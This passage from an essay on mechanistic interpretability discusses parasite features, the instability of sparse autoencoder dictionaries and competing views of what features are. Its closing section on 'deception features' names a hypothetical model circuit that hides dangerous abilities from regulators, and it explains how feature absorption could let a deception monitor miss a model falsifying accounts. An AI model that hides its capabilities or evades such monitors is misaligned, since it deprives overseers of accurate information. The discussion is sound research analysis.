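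Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried again with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then stretches or skews two of the new coordinates. This time the search succeeded. In one example, the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Copying one coordinate from the source should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. At their best layer, such exchanges gave the predicted answer more than 96 per cent of the time on sums they had not used to train the map.

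We would expect this if the model carries. The coordinate even seems to pass Hacking's test, since the researchers use it to produce an effect in something else. Yet when they removed both special coordinates, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12 per cent on average, give or take 0.13, so removing the supposed carry may have done a little damage. Losing a carry should do far more, since cutting the carry wire of the calculator in the first section would leave only 55 per cent of its answers correct.

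### The neuron that does nothing

A thought experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows how this can happen. An English-language model has to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "the man next to the counter", and some direction in the model controls the choice. Suppose the model is given another unit that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and nothing else in the model uses that unit's output. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, but a researcher can find a variable in it that makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

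In a simplified version with numbers, let g be the idle unit and v the value that controls the verb. A negative v gives "is" and a positive v gives "are". Since "a man" and "a woman" are both singular, v is −1 for both.

| | g | v | v − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The man, with g copied from the woman and v − g kept | 1 | 1 | 0 |

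The researcher uses a reversible linear map to describe the model with the coordinates g and v − g instead of g and v. When she copies g from the woman to the man and keeps v − g at 0, she seems to be changing only the gender. But g rises by 2, so v must also rise by 2, and the model continues with "are". The connection between gender and the verb comes from the map and not from the model, much as it came from the re-description of the idle circuit in the same-or-different task.

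Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a discriminating direction, which separates two kinds of input, as g separates masculine from feminine subjects, with a steering direction. A large enough change along the steering direction reliably changes the output, as a change in v does. Both directions can be real, but the network does not use one to set the other.

They also prove a theorem about when this is possible. In words, it requires that

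- the network has a direction that separates the two kinds of input,
- it has a different direction that steers the output, and
- the inputs of each kind lie close enough together along the discriminating direction, compared with how far they are from the point at which the output changes.

Some linear map will then make the network pass the test for an algorithm in which the distinction between the inputs controls the output. This holds even if the two directions are at right angles and concern unrelated things.

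So allowing only linear maps is not enough. Restricting the map to rotations helps somewhat, because a rotation cannot magnify a difference. In our example, exchanging along the diagonal between g and v would raise v only from −1 to 0, which is on the border between "is" and "are". But if the idle unit had values of −3 and 3, the same exchange would raise v to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations that needs a wider gap of this kind.

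### Parasites in real models

Real models contain many directions that separate inputs, even without units added by researchers. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia 1B, a small language model, to link masculine subjects to singular verbs and feminine subjects to plural ones. They found such a link, although neither competent English speakers nor the model follows this rule. They repeated the experiment on two other models. In one, GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did at least as well as the more flexible map.

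Another experiment used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about the sentiment. The model should rely on the adjectives, but the researchers trained a map on Llama that linked entertainment to a positive sentiment and food to a negative one. Copying the topic from a sentence about breakfast to one about a concert then pushed the model towards "negative", although both sentences praised their subjects. On average, such exchanges made the word predicted by the map about 37 times more likely relative to the other word.

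They tested this map on nouns and adjectives not used to train it, so a parasite can pass a test with new words, like the test with new names in the previous section. The model separates food from entertainment for these new words too, and it can shift towards "negative" whatever the sentence is about, so a link between the two carries over to new sentences. Success with new inputs therefore can't show that the model itself makes the link.

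### Where the carry lies

To find out whether the carry in Llama was a parasite, Sutter and colleagues mapped the plane formed by the two special coordinates. They moved random sums to chosen points on the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry lie at one end of a region in the middle, and sums without one lie at the other. Moving a sum within this region doesn't change the answer. The answer goes up or down by ten only if the sum moves far enough perpendicular to the line between the two ends. So if we move 27 + 64 to where sums without a carry normally lie, the model should still answer 91.

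Real subject-verb agreement is quite different. A model should continue "the key next to the counter" with "is" and "the keys next to the counter" with "are". When Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on sentences like these, the singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural ones in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separates the inputs can therefore also steer the output. If we move a singular sentence to where the plural sentences normally lie, the model produces a plural verb.

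They also used the same method to train maps for changes that no carry makes. These maps used the difference between sums with and without a carry to raise or lower the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. With the map for 3, copying from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. Every one of these maps worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. This shows that a map of this kind would have succeeded whether or not the model carries, though it doesn't prove that the map for ten is a parasite.

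Sutter and colleagues caution that when researchers remove part of a language model, other parts may take over its function, as other studies have found. The drop of 0.3 points in the removal experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model does not need the two coordinates, but it does not prove that the model normally leaves them unused. Sutter and colleagues also point out that the model may have a genuine carry elsewhere, in a form that a linear map would miss.

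Another difficulty is that they have no exact definition of a parasite. The two directions are supposed to work independently in the model, but they admit that it is hard to say in general what this means. The meaning is clear enough for gender and verb number, but less clear for the carry, because whether a carry is due affects the tens digit in any correct sum. The case against the carry in Llama therefore depends on the layout of the plane and the removal experiment, which together seem quite convincing for this variable.

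### An earlier dispute about illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. In their cases, one direction separates the inputs but has no effect later in the network, while another, which they called dormant, can have an effect but normally stays at the same value. A change along the diagonal between the two uses differences along the first to change the value along the second, which then affects later parts of the network. They argued that the model does not use a variable found in this way, because part of it lies in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network.

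Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real variable may lie partly in such a direction. Suppose an early layer writes a variable equally into two units, and a later layer reads only the first. Both units rise and fall with the variable, so its natural direction is the diagonal. The variable is still real even though the diagonal combines a unit that the later layer reads with one that it doesn't.

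This is a good reply to the claim that every such mixture is an illusion, but it doesn't help much with parasites. As Sutter and colleagues point out, neither of a parasite's two directions has to be idle or dormant. A model may well use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses the direction for verb number all the time. The problem is that the parasite joins two directions that the model keeps apart, which can happen even if the model uses both.

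### Questions, relative clauses and what control shows

The problem also affects attempts to test grammars on language models. In "which book did the girl read?", the phrase "which book" is the object of "read", although it comes at the start. Linguists call the phrase a filler and the empty place after "read" a gap. Relative clauses such as "the book that the girl read" also have a filler and a gap, and many linguists think both constructions involve the same grammatical relation.

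In 2025, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald used interchange interventions to find a variable for the filler and the gap in one construction, then checked whether it also controlled a language model's predictions in others. It largely did, though the results also depended on how common a construction is, the type of filler and the surrounding words. They concluded that language models treat these constructions in similar ways, as linguistic theory suggests.

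The transfer is informative because a separate mechanism for each construction would not have produced it. But it doesn't rule out a parasite that all the constructions share. A model might have one direction that registers a filler and another that makes an object less likely after a verb, and a map could connect them. Ruling this out would require checking whether sentences with a filler already lie where the model predicts a gap, as plural subjects lie where it predicts a plural verb. Boguraev is also one of three lead authors on the paper about parasites, so the researchers who use this method are aware of the risk.

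If changing a direction reliably changes an output, then the later layers of the network respond to that direction. This may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. But a carry must also be produced by the units digits, and this must happen during ordinary addition, not only when a researcher intervenes. Like the chemist with his kettle, a researcher can produce a real effect while being wrong about what she is manipulating.

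A more demanding test for a carry would check which sums the model gets wrong after researchers remove the supposed carry. If the carry was genuine and no other part of the model compensated, the model would make the same errors as the calculator with the cut wire, and only on sums that need a carry. There would be no reason to expect that pattern after removing a parasite.

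## Features found by sparse autoencoders

The researchers who looked for a carry in Llama knew in advance what they wanted to find, but nobody has a list of everything a language model keeps track of. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to produce such a list from the model's activations. They call the items features, and they disagree about whether features are parts of the model or only a convenient way to describe its activations.

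### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic described a unit, or neuron, in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So although units are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, a unit need not correspond to a single property. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction in the space of unit activations. This is possible because only a few of the properties are present in any one text.

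Suppose a layer has two units and three properties with these directions:

| Property | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Citation | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Web request | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1's activation rises for both Korean text and citations, which are unrelated, so the unit is hard to interpret on its own. But each property has its own direction in activation space, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to find these directions.

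### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder learns a dictionary of items, each with its own direction. The encoder calculates how strongly each item is present in an activation by multiplying the activation by a set of weights for that item, adding a fixed amount, and replacing a negative result with zero. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, excludes negative strengths because features are supposed to combine by addition. The decoder then multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

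Korean text with a strength of 5 gives the activation (3, 4). If the encoder uses the three directions as its weights and adds nothing, the strengths are

Korean text: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

citation: 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0

web request: −1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = −3, which becomes 0

The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4). The autoencoder is less accurate when several properties are present at once. If we add a web request with a strength of 2, the activation becomes (1, 4), and the encoder outputs 3.8 for Korean text instead of 5, and 0 for the web request instead of 2.

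At the start of training, the directions are random. The program adjusts them, along with the encoder's weights, to reduce

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises the use of many items, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at 0.1, here are three ways to describe (3, 4):

| Korean text | Citation | Web request | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
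|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, and only the penalty favours the one with a single item. The third does slightly better than both, because understating a strength lowers the penalty. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by using TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest items.

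Real dictionaries have thousands or millions of unnamed items. A language model usually reads some texts on which an item is active and writes a description, such as "Korean text". Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts which other texts make the item active.

### What "feature" can mean

Researchers use the word "feature" for at least four things, and the definitions make claims of different strength:

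| A feature is | What "there is a feature for Korean text" claims |
|---|---|
| a neuron | a single unit responds to Korean text |
| a direction | some combination of units varies with Korean text |
| a learned dictionary item | an autoencoder has an item that is active on Korean text |
| a node in a causal graph | something in the model responds to Korean text and affects what the model does next |

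An item in a dictionary exists, but it may exist only in the autoencoder. Directions also exist in a trivial sense, since any combination of units is a direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this and define a feature as a direction or group of directions, whether or not it means anything. They require separate evidence for its meaning. Only the causal definition makes a feature a hypothetical construct in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense.

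The word "feature" is ambiguous in a second way, because it can refer to something in the model or something in the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish these using the philosophical terms "vehicle" and "content". For example, a direction in a layer may be the vehicle, and Korean text the content. Which contents a model represents is a separate question from which vehicles it uses to represent them.

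### Training twice from different random numbers

If autoencoders discover a model's own features, two of them trained on the same model should find roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had a list of 32,768 items and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The two autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights.

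The items in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the items of the two dictionaries with an algorithm that makes the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by decoder directions, and if each pair of directions was within about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a pair is very unlikely to fall within 45 degrees by chance. By this test, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their items. For dictionaries of 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

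A realist could say that the model has more features than one dictionary can hold, so each training run finds a different sample. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders, which lets us test a simple version of this reply, in which each run draws its items at random from one long list. An item would then be missing from a given other dictionary with a probability of 0.58, and from all eight others with a probability of 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent. But about 35 per cent of a dictionary's items appeared in none of the others. So some items must be far easier to find than others, or some are not on any common list.

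How often an item is active partly explains this. The most frequently active items tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and the rarest in only one, but quite a few unshared items were active more often than the shared ones. Some unshared items were also interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although its partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated.

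The overlap also depends on how the autoencoders are trained. It was higher for autoencoders with the penalty on strengths than for TopK autoencoders, and earlier researchers had found over 90 per cent overlap using the older penalty method and smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

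### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes which items appear. A small dictionary may have one item for mathematics where a larger one has separate items for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. If the larger dictionary only listed finer parts of the same things, we could treat it as a more precise instrument for observing them.

Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by moving items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the transferred items could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many of the dictionary's items had parts of their own. An item for Einstein, for example, broke down into items for scientists,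 Germany and famous people. Enlarging a dictionary had therefore added some new information but also combined simpler items into compounds, rather than producing smaller and smaller units.

David Chanin and colleagues found a more awkward problem, which they called feature absorption. An autoencoder may have an item that seems to mean "starts with L" and is active on most such words, but not on "lion", because a more specific item for "lion" also encodes its first letter.

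The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. The autoencoder can rebuild this activation from two dictionary items, each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2, or from a single item along the diagonal at a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is lower for the single item, whether or not the model treats the first letter and the animal separately. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in autoencoders of many designs, and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

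These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each dictionary item is a separate part of the model. The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size and sparsity, and the model's parts should not depend on those choices. An autoencoder may still find real parts but join some of them together.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. In many of their tests, these autoencoders rebuilt the activations about as well as those for trained models did, and the descriptions of their features scored about the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description score therefore cannot establish that a feature means anything to the model.

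An autoencoder can find an item for "lion" even in an untrained network, because the network still produces different activations for different words and "lion" is in the text. Such an item tracks something real in the text, but not anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every trained model with a random one and measuring how abstract the items are. An abstract item, such as one that is active on sarcasm in any wording, would be harder to explain by the input alone.

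### Can researchers make the list stable?

Some researchers have responded to the differences between runs by trying to train better autoencoders. Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should aim for consistency and routinely measure it. With suitable choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between the matched directions of separately trained TopK autoencoders, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In earlier work, researchers trained two autoencoders together with an objective that rewarded agreement. That may produce a better dictionary, but because the autoencoders were trained to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the items in the dictionary exist.

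A more ambitious reply came in October 2026 from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start by assuming that features exist. Each activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, and different combinations occur with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, if the directions are also distinct enough,

- no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K items per text,
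- only the original dictionary can do it with M items and at most K per text, and
- a dictionary with fewer than M items needs at least 2K of them for some text.

They explain the idea with a person whose window overlooks a tree and a sidewalk. Using one word for the pair would save a word as long as the two always appear together. But to describe a tree without a sidewalk, the person would have to say "sidewalktree" and then "nosidewalk", two words instead of one. Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk are better once the person has enough different scenes to describe.

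The proof assumes that a language model has such a list, so it does not show that one exists. Peng and colleagues also derive that a dictionary that is too small should, with the right sparsity, approximately recover the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search.

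About 70 per cent of the items in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 items had a match in all five larger sizes of dictionary. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their items. An older method, which looks for the directions along which activations vary most, usually gave no matches and never more than 15 per cent.

Their third prediction, about feature splitting, was that a general item that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its specific cases. They looked at word beginnings, places and species. At every level of generality, recovery was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, and some general items did fade and then return. So the splitting of a general item does not show that it was never a real unit, at least in models of this kind.

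The results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. A small dictionary may consist mostly of common features that appear in every run, while a large one adds many rare features that vary between runs. The proportion of shared features can then fall as the dictionary grows, even though their number rises. For instance, 70 per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, and 30 per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000.

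The agreement is weaker evidence than Perrin had for molecules. He compared results from resin grains and radium, while all these dictionaries come from one method, which always looks for a few directions that add up to the model's activation. It may find similar items because the texts contain similar subjects, as in Heap's untrained networks. Peng and colleagues have made it much less likely that the common items are accidents of a particular training run, but none of the matches shows that the model uses them.

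### Features as the variables of the model's own procedure

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are realists. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them, and they apply the no-miracles argument twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle if their internal states did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world.
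2. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at each layer, and interventions show that the states it names really are representations. This too would be a miracle if the explanation were not close to the network's own procedure.
3. So we should believe that networks have features, as variables in their computations, and that our best explanations approximately describe them.

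Their conditions for a state to be a representation are essentially the three we met in the same-or-different task.

The second step fits the modular addition network well, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give that network as an example. It fits sparse autoencoders less well, because they are trained to reconstruct activations and their success at doing so is unsurprising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network's own explanation is unique. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well but share less than half of their items, the argument supports both, and choosing between them requires other grounds.

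Researchers who use sparse autoencoders know that doing so means assuming that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. If a model stores something differently, the autoencoder will still return a list of directions.

Interventions provide better evidence than reconstruction does. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Later layers evidently respond to the feature's direction. But the model never reaches such a value on its own, and the parasite features in the previous section show that successful control is not enough. The researchers would also have to show that the feature's ordinary values help produce the model's ordinary answers about the bridge.

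### Is there one true set?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that a network has a single correct set of features. For example, if a network takes café orders for hot coffee, iced coffee, hot tea and iced tea, we could describe it with four properties (hot, iced, coffee and tea) or with the four drinks. We could even use a separate item for each order in the training data, which would make the description a lookup table.

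If each property has a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others, representing hot coffee takes two property items with a total strength of 2, but only one drink item with a strength of 1.41. The sparse autoencoder will therefore learn items for drinks rather than properties, even if the next layer uses only temperature to select the cup. The theorem about unique dictionaries does not prevent this, because the strengths in our café never vary and nobody orders a drink that is both hot and iced.

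A realist can answer that the next layer provides evidence of which description is more accurate. If one change from "hot" to "iced" changes the cup for both coffee and tea, the network has a common cause for the two drinks, as Davies's mirror constraint requires. If the change has to be made separately for each drink, the four-drink description is more accurate. So the doubt is a good reason not to trust the autoencoder's choice, but it does not show that the descriptions are equally accurate. The answer may also differ from task to task. A model that has memorised people's birthdays may really have something like a separate item for each person.

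Williams and colleagues object on more general grounds to what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation but need explaining in another. So they think feature splitting is not necessarily a failure, and that we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict and intervene, which depends partly on our purpose.

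The pluralist view that descriptions at different levels can all be correct is sensible when a mathematics feature splits into algebra and geometry features. It is less helpful when dictionaries trained with different random seeds contain different features, because two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data for the same purpose, are not descriptions at different levels. Biology also has several levels of description, but two laboratories should still list the same organs for the same frog. A pluralist has to explain the difference between the dictionaries in some other way, perhaps by treating both as incomplete lists.

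Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also look to biology but put more weight on testing. They want researchers to find the components that work together to produce a network's behaviour. A component may be spread over many units, and networks can be more or less divisible into components.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a part of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found units that seemed to detect curves and traced how earlier layers built curves out of lines. This circuit has about 50,000 weights in five layers. To check whether the units were responding only to particular curved objects, the researchers tried artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the units still responded. They then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much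 as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one the explanation would probably have failed if it were false.

A list of dictionary items is not enough to pass a comparable test, because it omits how the items produce one another or the output. Researchers would also have to write down those steps and build something that follows them. Nobody has done this for more than small parts of a network.

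### Features as useful tools

The pragmatic view is closest to instrumentalism. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ways to detect harmful requests and found that simple probes on a model's activations did better than probes on a sparse autoencoder's features, particularly for kinds of request not in the training data. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Later that year it proposed that researchers choose methods by their measured progress on concrete tasks and worry less about complete explanations of how models work.

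This has the advantage that a method can clearly fail. Sparse autoencoders failed at that task, whether or not features are real. They may still be useful for other things, such as suggesting new hypotheses, where an incomplete list is not a serious problem.

Joshi and colleagues think that a method's usefulness needs its own explanation, because a method that works on today's test may fail when the inputs change. They separate three questions. The first is whether a feature is active when a model refuses a request. The second is whether changing the feature changes how often the model refuses. The third is whether, on a particular occasion when the model complied, a different value of the feature would have made it refuse. An autoencoder by itself helps only with the first question. Interventions answer the second, and answering the third requires both interventions and assumptions about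 how the model works.

In their view, experiments rule out some hypotheses and leave a group that nobody has yet told apart. They do not claim that better experiments would reveal one true list. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, can look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two dictionaries may likewise give the same results in every experiment so far and different results in the next. This position is more cautious than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, but it gives the pragmatist a reason to care about causes, because causes determine when a useful item will stop being useful.

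### What a "deception feature" would be

Suppose an item is active on passages about lying, and a researcher labels it "deception". Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, so a joke, a novel or an honest mistake does not count. Williams and colleagues stress that it is controversial whether language models have intentions at all. The item might be active when a model reads a spy story, writes one, or misleads a user, and only in the last case could the model itself be deceiving anyone. The label also claims different things on different views:

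| View | What the label asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary item only | the item is active mainly on text about deception | it is just as active on other text |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | the model has a variable for deception and uses it | removing it does not affect anything to do with deception |
| No single true set | the item is one way of grouping such cases | the model handles the cases in the group quite differently |
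| Williams and colleagues | for a stated purpose, it helps to treat the item as representing deception | another description of its content supports better predictions |
| Kästner and Crook | a component has a known role in how the model deceives | a copy built to play that role behaves differently |
| Pragmatic | the item helps people to detect or prevent deception | a simpler method works better on new cases |

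Description scores can support only the first claim in the table, but interventions can support more. In the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a user asked the model to forget a word, and it responded that it had. When the researchers increased the activation of a feature associated with inner conflict, the model instead produced the word and responded that it could not forget it. So features of this kind can affect whether a model's answer is honest. But one case does not show that the feature normally prevents false claims, or that low activation causes them.

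Even if a developer found a real variable for deception, they would not necessarily know what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each cause a model to conceal something. The first causes it to hide dangerous abilities from regulators, the second to withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third to respond to a description of chest pain by withholding a diagnosis and sending the user to emergency care. A single label could cover all three, though a developer would want to remove only the first.

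Absorption also makes it risky to rely on an item's label. A dictionary might have a general item for deception and a more specific one for falsified accounts. If the specific item absorbs the general one, a monitor that tracks only the "deception" item could miss a model falsifying accounts, even though the item's description would still look accurate on almost every other example.
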